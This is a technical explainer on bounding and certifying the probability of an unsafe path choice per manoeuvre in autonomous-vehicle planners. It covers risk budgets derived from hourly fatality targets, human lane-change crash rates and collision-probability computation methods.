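# Bounding the probability of failure per manoeuvre in autonomous vehicle path planning, and certifying the bound

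## What a failure bound per manoeuvre says

A failure bound per manoeuvre is an upper limit on the probability that an autonomous vehicle chooses an unsafe path during one driving action, such as a lane change, a left turn or a merge. A complete bound specifies the action, the limit, the confidence level and the conditions under which it holds. For example, a bound could be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the vehicle chooses an unsafe path in at most one in ten million lane changes on motorways, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. Road-safety statistics usually count crashes per mile or per hour, while a bound per manoeuvre covers a single action, and a vehicle can act on it while driving.

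### The planner and its failures

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and the control layer converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning further into the route, the behaviour (change lanes or stay) and the motion plan, a timed series of points for the car to pass through. A bound per manoeuvre concerns the behaviour and the motion plan.

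An automated car is travelling at 90 km/h behind a lorry on a motorway. A faster car is approaching in the lane to its left at 130 km/h, 60 metres back, and the planner must decide whether to move in ahead of it. If the automated car holds its speed and the driver behind takes one second to react, that driver must then brake at about 1.6 m/s² to stay ten metres clear. Suppose the safety condition is that a lane change never forces anyone to brake harder than 3 m/s². This lane change meets it. With a gap of 40 metres, the driver would have to brake at 3.3 m/s², so choosing that gap would be a planning failure, even though the driver would probably brake in time. A planning failure is a manoeuvre in which the chosen path breaks the stated safety condition, whether or not a crash follows. These figures are illustrative, as is the target of one failure in ten million. UN Regulation 157 already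 permits automated driving at up to 130 km/h with lane changes, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) confines regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

Now suppose the radar reports 130 km/h for a car doing 150. The 60-metre gap then requires braking at 4.2 m/s² and the path is unsafe, but this is a perception failure, because the planner's choice was correct for the traffic data it received. If the steering motor fails halfway across, that is a hardware failure. A bound on the planner alone therefore holds only if the positions and speeds the planner receives are accurate to within a stated error.

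Recalls from 2026 include both kinds of fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice to the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's robotaxis might correctly detect a flooded lane on a faster road but wrongly decide to slow down rather than stop. Zoox's software might fail to detect heavy smoke, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that smoke had hidden. The case closest to the motorway example involves 223 test vehicles from the developer Avride, which could move into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there or keeping an adequate margin from it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). The stated cause does not make clear whether the software had registered the other vehicle properly.

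Ambiguous cases like Avride's need a rule for attributing failures, fixed before counting begins, or the same log will yield different totals. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives one for a mobile robot, in which each component guarantees something as long as its stated assumptions hold. The rule attributes a failure to whichever clause broke first: the assumption about the environment, the accuracy of perception, the drive's tracking of commands, or the safety margin of the deciding component. If two break at the same instant, the one earlier in that list counts as the cause. However, if the deciding component first pushed another component outside its assumptions, the failure is attributed to the deciding component. In a car, the rule would therefore attribute a failure to the planner if it had demanded a swerve beyond what the steering could track.

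No such rule works on a system without internal boundaries. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024 Tesla replaced its whole chain, from camera images to steering and braking, with a single neural network. The bound for such an "end-to-end" network has to cover perception and planning together.

### The limit and the confidence

Written formally, the claim is

P(failure) ≤ p, with confidence 1 − δ,

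where the probability refers to a random lane change from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which the developer designed the system. Developers often write this domain as a list of limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), which deals with automated parking, puts light rain at under 0.25 cm per hour and heavy snow at visibility under half a kilometre. Limits like these settle which situations may occur, and a probability also needs to know how often they do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, therefore treat the domain as a probability distribution over scenarios. In their worked example, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving in a city and 9 per cent of summer driving. The streets and the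 software stay the same, yet the vehicle has two failure probabilities.

The limit p is an upper limit on the probability that a manoeuvre fails. At p = 10⁻⁷, a fleet that makes ten million lane changes should expect at most one failure. Readers often confuse p with δ, which is the probability that the data happened to be favourable and the method therefore returned a limit that the planner does not meet.

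Suppose an authority certified that a planner's failure probability was at most p, one in ten million, whenever it completed a million lane changes without a failure. If lane changes fail independently with probability ε, the planner completes N of them without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε just above p, that is about 0.90. The authority would certify such an unfit planner about nine times in ten, so its certificates would carry only 10 per cent confidence. More test driving would reduce δ, the risk of certifying an unfit planner, but would not change the planner. At 95 per cent confidence, the remaining 5 per cent is the risk that the whole certificate is wrong, not the share of lane changes that are unsafe. If the certificate is wrong, the fleet's failure rate stays above the stated limit until somebody notices.

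Some assessors use "confidence" differently, to mean their degree of belief after combining prior judgement with the data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, require 95 per cent confidence in this sense that a failure probability lies under a bound b. The bound and the confidence in it are still separate quantities. In the seasonal example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the bound stays at one failure in a thousand, while adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises confidence in it from 0.844 to about 0.899.

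### Three readings of "per manoeuvre"

The probability of failure in situation x is r(x). An average, or marginal, bound requires the mean of r(x) over the whole mix of lane changes to stay below p. A situation-specific, or conditional, bound requires r(x) ≤ p for the vehicle's current situation, given what its sensors report. A worst-case bound requires r(x) ≤ p in every situation the domain permits.

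The table gives invented figures for one planner with a target of 1 failure per ten million lane changes.

| Conditions | Failures per 10 million lane changes | Share of lane changes, whole year | Contribution to average | Share, winter | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 | 65% | 0.13 |
| Dry, night | 0.8 | 15% | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Rain, day | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.50 |
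| Rain, night | 40 | 1% | 0.40 | 5% | 2.00 |
| All | | 100% | **0.88** | 100% | **2.79** |

The planner meets the bound on average over the year. On rainy nights, its probability of failure per lane change is 40 times the target, and those nights account for nearly half its failures but only 1 per cent of its lane changes. In winter, it fails to meet even the average bound, although the software hasn't changed.

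Each row is still an average over different situations. A situation-specific bound has to distinguish a rainy night with an empty left lane from one on which a car is approaching fast through spray. Blake, Bordallo and colleagues (2018), in *FPR*, compute such a bound. Their algorithm takes a probability distribution for each obstacle's position from perception and returns an upper bound on the collision risk of each candidate path. They assume that no path can be certified collision-free, because perception is uncertain. The bound is only as good as the input distributions, and recorded data alone cannot fully correct them, because when situations vary continuously, no method can give a useful guarantee for each one without assumptions about how the situations are distributed.

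Worst-case bounds need different assumptions. If the driver behind may accelerate without limit to close the gap, almost no lane change is safe. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "reasonable worst cases", in which the people who react to the vehicle act as adversaries, but within limits set by law and domain knowledge.

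A worst-case bound implies the other two. If the vehicle carries out only lane changes whose true situation-specific risk is below p, their average risk is also below p. Neither of the other two bounds implies a worst-case bound, which matters because the average is by far the easiest of the three to estimate from data.

### Manoeuvres, decisions and miles

A lane change takes several seconds, and a planner may revise its path ten times in each of them. The planner in *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (2025) does so every 0.1 seconds. Over 6,900 recorded motorway scenarios it went through 591,213 planning cycles, about 86 per scenario. It found a feasible path in 98.1 to 98.8 per cent of cycles, depending on the recording, and kept finding one from start to finish in 96.1 to 97.5 per cent of scenarios. (Failure here means that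 no feasible path turned up, which is not the same as a crash.)

If cycles had failed independently, only about 19 to 35 per cent of scenarios would have had no failures. Failures evidently cluster, and the published rates imply about 40 failed cycles for every failed scenario. Salako and Muhammad, who define reliability per decision, acknowledge that successive decisions are dependent and that assuming independence is at best an approximation. A conservative bound per manoeuvre doesn't need that assumption, because the probability that at least one of m decisions fails is never more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities. For a five-second lane change with 50 decisions and a target of 10⁻⁷, each decision is then allowed a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is safe but stricter than necessary when failures cluster.

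The number of manoeuvres depends on a convention for counting them. The FrenetiX planner, one of two that *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines, computes a new trajectory every cycle, even when it doesn't need one. The paper's testing tool counts a new trajectory as a change of plan only when the summed distance between it and the old one exceeds a threshold. A failure bound needs a similar rule for a lane change that the vehicle abandons halfway, which could count as one manoeuvre, two or none.

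Other safety claims use different denominators. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many miles a vehicle must drive to support a claim that its failure probability per mile is below p. He et al. cite thresholds of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. Because the denominators differ, the smaller threshold is not necessarily harder to meet. Converting a rate per mile or per hour to a rate per lane change requires the number of lane changes per mile or per hour.

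### Residual risk and three kinds of claim

He and colleagues generalise the average reading. They define residual risk as the expected value of f(x) over scenarios x, where f(x) is 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is not, so residual risk is the failure rate. The distribution of scenarios depends on the vehicle as well as its surroundings, since a car that cuts in more often will encounter more angry braking from other drivers.

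They then compare three ways to make a claim about it. An empirical estimate comes from running many tests, usually in simulation, and reporting the share of failures with a confidence interval. They object that simulated cars and traffic differ from real ones, so the estimate may be too low, while testing on real roads costs too much and endangers people. A deterministic proof establishes that f(x) = 0 in every possible scenario. For complex AI models in open traffic, this takes an enormous amount of computation and gives overcautious results, and they know of no autonomous vehicle that anyone has shown to be crash-free. They favour "provable probabilistic safety", a proof that residual risk lies below a threshold θ. Such a proof allows for failures in some rare scenarios, so statistical methods can contribute to it, and developers can lower θ step by step as the system improves.

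There is a strong case for the third option as a goal, but the method is unfinished. The proof has to bound the difference between modelled traffic and traffic on real roads, which also weakens simulation, and He and colleagues accept that such errors remain hard to identify and quantify. Their residual risk is also an average, so the planner in the table would pass on its yearly figures, which combine rainy nights with all other driving.

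### Permitting one action and forbidding another

A bound per manoeuvre is useful in practice because the vehicle usually has an alternative, such as staying behind the lorry. If the planner in the table declined every lane change on rainy nights, the yearly average for the remaining lane changes would fall from 0.88 to about 0.5 per ten million. With a bound for each situation, the planner could be more selective, refusing a tight gap in the spray and accepting an empty lane a minute later. The p-Sulu planner in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) already lets its user set a limit on the probability of breaking a constraint and plans within it. Blake and colleagues propose discarding paths above a risk threshold and choosing among the rest for comfort and efficiency. Aviation authorities also certify automatic landing against limits per landing.

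Avride's fix was a cruder version of the same thing. After the software updates it listed for NHTSA, its vehicles do not change lanes when they identify a potential traffic conflict. Such a rule still needs a threshold, because almost every lane change on a busy motorway involves some potential conflict, and a failure bound is one principled way to set it. Refusing a lane change also carries risk, because a car that abandons one halfway, or brakes hard behind the lorry after declining the gap, is carrying out another manoeuvre that needs its own bound.

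## Turning an hourly safety target into a number per manoeuvre

Safety targets for vehicles usually limit deaths per hour or per kilometre, so a developer who needs a limit p on the probability of failure per lane change must derive it from the whole-vehicle target. The value of p depends on how often the vehicle performs each manoeuvre, how often a failure kills someone and what the developer counts as a failure. Reasonable choices of these can change p by a factor of a hundred or more.

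### The hourly target

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, leaves manufacturers to define how much remaining risk is acceptable. A footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation (one death in ten million hours), based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mainly adds rules for automated parking, leaves that figure unchanged.

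*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the footnote's figure is only an example. A manufacturer may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries, collisions or impact energy. The footnote's figure covers everyone involved in an accident, including people outside the automated vehicle. It also averages over all kinds of road and vehicle, whereas under the guidance a robotaxi would be compared with taxis and a driverless freight service with trucks. The figure includes careless drivers, which is a reason to choose a stricter target, because under the regulation manufacturers should consider how competent and careful drivers perform. A target could also start from public opinion. In survey evidence cited by He and colleagues, half of respondents would accept automated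 vehicles with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population, but converting that to an hourly figure requires knowing how much each person travels.

### The risk budget

An hourly target H works as a budget that all manoeuvres share:

n₁p₁s₁ + n₂p₂s₂ + … ≤ H

For each type of manoeuvre, n is the number per hour, p is the probability of failure and s is the chance that a failure kills someone (or the average number of deaths per failure, if one failure can kill several people). Adding up n × p × s over all types gives the expected number of deaths per hour. This formula holds even if failures are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

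Suppose a vehicle performs 100 manoeuvres an hour, all equally risky, and one failure in 100 causes a death. Then p = 10⁻⁷ / (100 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁷. This is the target used for the motorway lane change, one failure in ten million manoeuvres. It matches the hourly figure only because the two guesses, 100 and 0.01, multiply to 1. The table shows p for other guesses.

| Manoeuvres per hour | 1 death per 10 failures | 1 per 100 | 1 per 1,000 |
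|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | **10⁻⁷** | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the risk left after ordinary testing tends to arise in rare conditions. One method they describe weights each simulated scenario by how often it occurs. The factor n weights types of manoeuvre in the same way, but lane changes on dry afternoons and on rainy nights share one value of p unless the developer enters them separately.

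The sum also has to include the driving between manoeuvres. On German motorways, lane changes rank third among causes of collisions, behind excessive speed (40 per cent) and following too closely (28 per cent), according to *Highway traffic data* (2019). Following a lorry has no natural start or end, so a developer could divide it into one-minute blocks and give each block its own limit. If this driving were left out, its share of the hourly target would be allotted to the lane changes.

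### Human lane changes and crashes

Measurements can replace some of the guesses. In *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004) recorded 8,667 lane changes by sixteen commuters in Virginia over 23,949 miles, or 0.36 per mile, which is about 22 an hour at 60 mph. They counted an overtaking manoeuvre completed within 45 seconds as one lane change, and counting each move separately would raise the rate to about 0.42 per mile.

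German data give a similar rate. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed 110,000 vehicles from drones above motorways near Cologne and recorded 5,600 complete lane changes. A typical vehicle was in view for 13.6 seconds, which gives about 13 lane changes per hour of driving. But a six-second lane change is recorded in full only if it begins in the first 7.6 seconds. Correcting for this gives roughly 24 an hour. *Highway traffic data* cites evidence that the rate also rises with traffic density, up to about 10 to 12 vehicles per kilometre of lane.

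The most useful crash count comes from Wang and Knipling (1994), who estimated in *Lane Change/Merge Crashes* that American vehicles were involved in 11.6 police-reported lane-change or merge crashes per 100 million miles in 1991. Dividing by 0.36 lane changes per mile gives about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per lane change, or one reported crash in three million lane changes. Including their estimate of unreported crashes raises this to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Both rates are rough because the crash data cover all American roads, while the lane-change data come from a few long-distance commuters a decade later. *Exploring the stimulative effect on following drivers in a consecutive lane-change* (2022) cites a newer figure of 863,100 sideswipe crashes in 2018. Sideswipes are a broader category, but using that count would still raise the reported rate less than fourfold.

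These crashes are also less deadly than most. Wang and Knipling found 225 deaths in 244,000 reported lane-change and merging crashes, or about one death per 1,100 crashes. Across all reported crashes that year, there was one death per 147 crashes. The rate was similar in 2023, when NHTSA counted 40,901 deaths in 6.14 million crashes. The guess of one death per 100 failures is therefore reasonable for an average crash but about ten times too high for a lane-change crash. It is closer for the motorway example, where the danger is a fast car approaching from behind. There was about one death per 390 crashes when another vehicle ran into the back of one that had just changed lanes, compared with one per 1,200 in side-on collisions.

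Putting 22 lane changes an hour and one death per 1,100 crashes into the formula gives p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ if lane changes may use the entire budget. A planner at that limit would crash during lane changes about 15 times as often as human drivers do. If lane changes instead get 0.54 per cent of the budget, their share of all road deaths in 1991, the limit falls to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, about a twelfth of the human rate. The hourly target is the same in both cases, so the limit here depends more on how the budget is divided than on any of the measurements.

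In Wang and Knipling's figures, lane-change crashes caused about 27 incapacitating injuries for every death. A limit derived from deaths does not account for these injuries, so it should also be compared with the human crash rate.

### Choosing the failure event

So far, a failure has meant a crash. In the motorway example, it means a lane change that would force another driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². Such events are far more common than crashes and far less likely to kill.

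Lee and colleagues rated how badly each lane change cut off a vehicle in the destination lane, from 1 (no conflict) to 7 (contact). About 5 per cent of the lane changes involved some conflict, and none ended in a crash. The table compares three possible failure events when lane changes receive 0.54 per cent of the hourly budget.

| Failure event | Human rate per lane change | Deaths per event | Resulting limit p |
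|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Any crash | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2,800 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Some conflict with a vehicle in the destination lane | 5 × 10⁻² | 1 in 170 million | 4 × 10⁻³ |

A limit of 10⁻⁷ means very little unless we name the event it applies to. Under this division of the budget, it is almost four times too lax for reported crashes and about 40,000 times stricter than necessary for conflicts.

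The last row depends on the questionable assumption that a conflict caused by a machine is as likely to end in death as one caused by a person. Human drivers who cut someone off often notice and correct their mistake. An automated planner might cause fewer conflicts but fail to correct the ones it does cause. Developers therefore need to estimate s from their own system's failures, which is difficult when those failures are rare.

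Counting only the automated vehicle's own crashes also misses crashes it causes between other vehicles. For example, the driver behind might brake hard to avoid it and be hit by a third car. Any death would still count towards the hourly target. A condition on forced braking covers this case.

Such a condition also needs exact parameters. For turns into traffic that has priority, the EU regulation assumes that the approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at no more than 3 m/s². (For lane changes it refers to UN Regulation 157.) The motorway example assumed a reaction time of one second. With the faster car closing at 40 km/h and ten metres to spare, the smallest acceptable gap is about 42 metres with a one-second reaction and 47 metres with a 1.5-second reaction. A planner that chooses a 45-metre gap therefore meets the condition only if the assumed reaction time is one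 second.

### From a manoeuvre to its decisions

Some methods bound the risk of each planning decision instead of the whole manoeuvre. By the union bound, the risk of the manoeuvre is at most the sum of the risks of its decisions. If the 60 decisions in a six-second lane change share its allowance of 10⁻⁷ equally, each may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁷ / 60, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. A developer could also divide the allowance unequally, for example by reserving half of it for the moment when the car crosses the lane marking.

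Assuming that decisions fail independently would hardly tighten the union bound. With probabilities this small, two independent failures in one lane change are so unlikely that the bound is almost identical to the exact answer. The union bound is conservative because failures cluster. A planner that misjudges the speed of the car behind will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, and the bound counts that one mistake many times.

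The size of this effect follows from an average. Let q be the average failure probability per decision, m the number of decisions, and K the average number of failed decisions in a lane change that has at least one. The expected number of failed decisions per lane change is mq, and it also equals K times the probability that the lane change fails. Hence

P(lane change fails) = mq / K.

If failures never occur together, K = 1 and the union bound is exact. If all 60 decisions fail together, K = 60, and each decision could have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. The clustering in *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (about 40 failed cycles out of 86) would give K ≈ 28 in a six-second lane change and allow about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per decision. But those were failures in which the planner found no feasible path, and they were common enough to count.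 Unsafe choices at a rate of one in ten million may cluster differently. A developer who has seen almost none of them cannot measure K, so the union bound is the safe option until someone can.

The number of decisions in a manoeuvre is partly a matter of convention. Lee and colleagues timed single lane changes from the first sideways movement until the car had settled in its new lane, and found an average of 6.28 seconds. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports 4.3 seconds on highways and 2.0 on local roads. At ten decisions a second, the allowance per decision for these three durations would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹ respectively. Replanning twice as often would halve the allowance, even though it may make the car safer by correcting a bad plan before the car has acted on it.

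### Common and rare manoeuvres

A hypothetical vehicle performs only two types of manoeuvre: routine ones, 100 times an hour, and swerves around debris, once every 100 hours. One failure in 100 is fatal for both types. If both have the same limit on failure probability per manoeuvre, p, that limit is about 10⁻⁷, and swerves use only a ten-thousandth of the budget. If each type instead gets half the budget, the limits are 5 × 10⁻⁸ for routine manoeuvres and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for swerves.

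Dividing the budget equally between routine manoeuvres and swerves makes the routine limit only twice as strict and the swerve limit 5,000 times looser. This suits a developer, who has little data on swerves, but a passenger whose car has to swerve then faces a one-in-2,000 chance of failure, when the planner matters most. A sensible compromise is to divide the budget according to expected deaths and also set a maximum p for every manoeuvre, however rare.

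The division should also take severity into account. Teoh (2023), in *Left-turn crashes and motorcycle safety*, found that in 26 per cent of fatal two-vehicle motorcycle crashes in the US from 2017 to 2021, the other vehicle was turning left in front of an oncoming motorcycle. A single severity figure for all left turns would hide that risk.

Developers also cannot assume that automated vehicles fail in the same situations as human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles in the US. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones. Jang also cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that under matched conditions the odds of an accident when turning were 1.98 times as high for automated vehicles as for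 human-driven ones. The two results are not directly comparable, because Abdel-Aty and Ding estimated odds rather than shares of crashes and included driver-assistance systems. Neither study gives a failure rate per turn, which would require a count of turns.

### Refusals, aborted lane changes and shifted risk

A planner that never changes lanes meets any limit on failures per lane change. A less extreme planner could keep failures low by moving only into empty lanes, but leave its passengers behind a slow lorry for an hour. A bound should therefore be reported with the share of requested or useful lane changes that the vehicle completes.

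Refusing manoeuvres can also move risk elsewhere. Suppose a planner at the illustrative limits (p = 10⁻⁷, one death per 100 failures) cuts its lane changes from 20 to 10 an hour. This reduces expected deaths by 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the refusals lead to one extra hard stop an hour, and such a stop fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the same severity, the stops add 2 × 10⁻⁸. Total risk rises, even though the failure rate per lane change stays the same, or falls if the planner refused the hardest cases. The increase is visible only in an hourly total that includes hard stops.

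Risk can also shift to other drivers. In Jang's data on the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that someone ran into them, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. Driverless vehicles may be good at not hitting things, but they might also brake in ways that surprise the people behind. Jang found no sign of such braking, since driverless vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52 against 65 per cent). But the mix of crashes cannot show whether driverless vehicles are hit from behind more often per hour.

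Aborted lane changes need their own counting rule, although Lee and colleagues classed only about 1 per cent of human drivers' lane changes as aborted, partial or unintentional. The simplest rule is to count every attempt as a manoeuvre, and to count an abort as a failure only if the vehicle's path broke the safety condition on the way out or back. A planner that aborts half its attempts and tries again then makes twice as many attempts for the same number of completed lane changes, so its limit per attempt has to be halved. Without that adjustment, a planner could lower its failure rate per attempt by starting lane changes on empty roads and abandoning them.

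Applying the rule requires a complete log. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle must record every aborted lane change, but it need only record the start and end of a lane change if they fall within the 30 seconds before an abort, a detected collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a trigger of the crash recorder. A vehicle that stored only this minimum would lack the count of uneventful lane changes needed to calculate its abort rate.

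## Computing the collision probability of a planned path

Before changing lanes, a vehicle can calculate the probability that its planned path will end in a collision. A prediction model supplies a probability distribution for where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The collision probability is the share of those possible futures in which the vehicle and another road user occupy the same space at the same time. The planner can then reject any path whose collision probability is too high. This bounds the probability of collision in that specific situation, but only if the predicted distribution is right.

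### Chance constraints

A chance constraint is a rule that the probability of a collision must stay at or below a chosen limit ε:

P(collision) ≤ ε

The planner looks for the quickest or smoothest path that satisfies the bound on collision probability. Robust planning is stricter and requires the path to be safe in every possible future. This works if errors have a hard limit, such as when the radar is never wrong by more than two metres. A Gaussian distribution has no such limit and gives every position on the road some probability, however small, so no path would pass.

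Computing the exact collision probability requires integrating over all possible positions of all road users at every moment, which usually takes too long for a planner that has a tenth of a second. According to *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), no tractable formula covers all distributions of these positions, although approximations exist for some. Planners therefore use bounds and approximations, which differ mainly in what they assume about the distribution.

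In the motorway example, forcing the driver behind to brake too hard already counts as a failure. The same methods apply if the planner treats the space this driver needs as part of the approaching car.

### Adding up the risk from each obstacle

The Fast Path Risk algorithm, which Blake and colleagues published in 2018, calculates an upper bound on risk for many candidate paths at once. Each path sweeps out an area A on the road. If obstacle k is small enough to treat as a point, and its position has probability density pₖ, the risk from that obstacle is the part of the density that lies inside A:

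Pₖ = ∫ pₖ(r) dr, taken over A

If the obstacles' positions are independent, the exact risk from all K of them is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_K). Blake and colleagues instead use the sum P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K. This is the union bound again, so it holds even when the position errors are related, for instance because one faulty sensor measured several cars.

Adding the densities of all K obstacles into one map also saves time, because the algorithm can then integrate that map once for each of the N paths. The work grows with N + K instead of N × K.

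Real cars have size and shape, though, so the standard method is to enlarge the path's swept area by the shape of the obstacle and then treat the obstacle as a point. But this enlargement is different for every pair of path and obstacle, so the amount of computation goes back up to N × K.

Blake and colleagues avoid this with what they call the convolution trick. A convolution slides one shape across another and records how much they overlap at each position. The first of their two convolutions uses the outlines of the path and the obstacle. If the obstacle lies partly inside the path, the outlines cross at least twice, and each crossing adds at least 1, so half the total is at least 1. The second uses the filled shapes, and if the obstacle lies wholly inside the path, the overlap divided by the obstacle's area is exactly 1. Together, these two values come to at least 1 for every obstacle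 position that results in a collision, so the result cannot underestimate the collision probability.

Convolutions can be carried out in any order. The algorithm therefore blurs each obstacle's outline and shape with its position error first, and adds the results into two maps, ∂G for outlines and G for filled shapes. The bound for a path with outline ∂A and area A is then

F = ∫ ∂A · ∂G + ∫ A · G

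The maps do not depend on the path, so with 400 paths and 35 parked cars, the planner prepares 35 obstacles and evaluates 400 paths instead of calculating all 14,000 path-car pairs.

The method was tested on 240,498 paths through 7,481 traffic scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.7 metres in each car's position. Computing the bound took about 10 milliseconds for each path after the first, roughly a hundredth of the time for the exact calculation. The bound was on average 2.7 times the exact risk, and between 1 and 10 times in 93 per cent of cases. If the same average ratio held at a limit of 10⁻⁷, the planner would in effect be limiting the exact risk to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is only modestly stricter.

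The published version suits a car park better than a motorway, because it ignores time and assumes that obstacles stay near one place. On a motorway, the car behind will drive over the same stretch of road a few seconds after the automated car has left it, and the method would count that as a collision. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out time can overestimate risk and keep the vehicle from moving, and they leave moving obstacles to future work. The bound also covers only obstacles that the perception system has detected. Blake and colleagues put the risk of a missed detection at about one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times the target for the lane change.

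### Gaussian position errors

If position errors are Gaussian, the collision probability at a given moment has an exact formula. *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2021) encloses the robot and the obstacle in ellipsoids. The difference between two Gaussian positions is itself Gaussian, and the ellipsoids overlap when a weighted square of that difference falls below a threshold. The probability of overlap is an infinite series, but the first few terms are usually enough.

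They compared several methods on one robot close to one obstacle:

| Method | Collision probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration (reference value) | 0.0568 | 4.4 s |
| Exact series | 0.0572 | 4.4 ms |
| Their fast upper bound | 0.0660 | 0.9 ms |
| Chance constraint with a straightened collision boundary | 0.1894 | 1.3 ms |
| Highest density anywhere on the robot's surface | 0.7168 | 229 ms |
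| Shapes enlarged by three standard deviations | 1 | 0.3 ms |

With a limit of 0.09, a planner using any of the first three methods would accept this position, and one using any of the last three would reject it. A loose bound is safe but makes the vehicle overly conservative. In a simulation with the highest sensor noise, a drone flew 9.5 metres to get past an obstacle when it used enlarged shapes, and 8.4 metres when it used the fast bound.

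An approximation that is too low is worse. One older method multiplies the density at the robot's centre by the robot's volume. In the comparison above, it gave 0.1027, nearly twice the true value. In the drone simulations, its values were too low, and the drone crashed in every run at the two lowest noise levels. The formula can therefore err in either direction, depending on the size of the objects relative to the position error.

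The derivation of the fast upper bound assumes that the weighted square never exceeds some maximum, but under a Gaussian distribution it has no maximum. Thomas and colleagues set one at the mean plus one standard deviation because this worked well in their experiments. The derivation therefore does not prove that the result is an upper bound, and a certificate would need that proof. They also consider only stationary obstacles.

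In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) consider a case closer to a lane change, with two cars and errors in the other car's heading as well as its position. They cover each car with overlapping circles that contain its whole rectangle and a little more, so the circles collide whenever the cars do. Three circles per car were accurate enough, and adding more gave negligible gains. The guarantee covers only the shapes, because they still evaluate the probability numerically on a grid of 20 by 20 points. At a limit of 10⁻⁷, the error of that step would need a bound too.

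The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random positions and counts the share that collide. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that it needed about 10,000 draws for a stable estimate, which took about 23 times as long as their method. With 1,000 draws, the estimate fluctuated so much that the planner could no longer find an acceptable path in four of eight simulated overtaking manoeuvres. With the circles, it completed the manoeuvre smoothly at all three noise levels they tried. But these tests allowed a collision probability of up to 0.2 per time step. At a probability of 10⁻⁷, a set of 10,000 draws would contain no collisions 99.9 per cent of the time, and an estimate accurate to within about 10 per cent would need a billion draws.

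### Sampling possible futures

Other drivers' behaviour is often far from Gaussian. The driver behind may hold speed, brake to make room or accelerate to close the gap, and an average of the three describes none of them. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) presents Safe Horizon MPC, a planner that works with any distribution that can be sampled. In model predictive control (MPC), a vehicle plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

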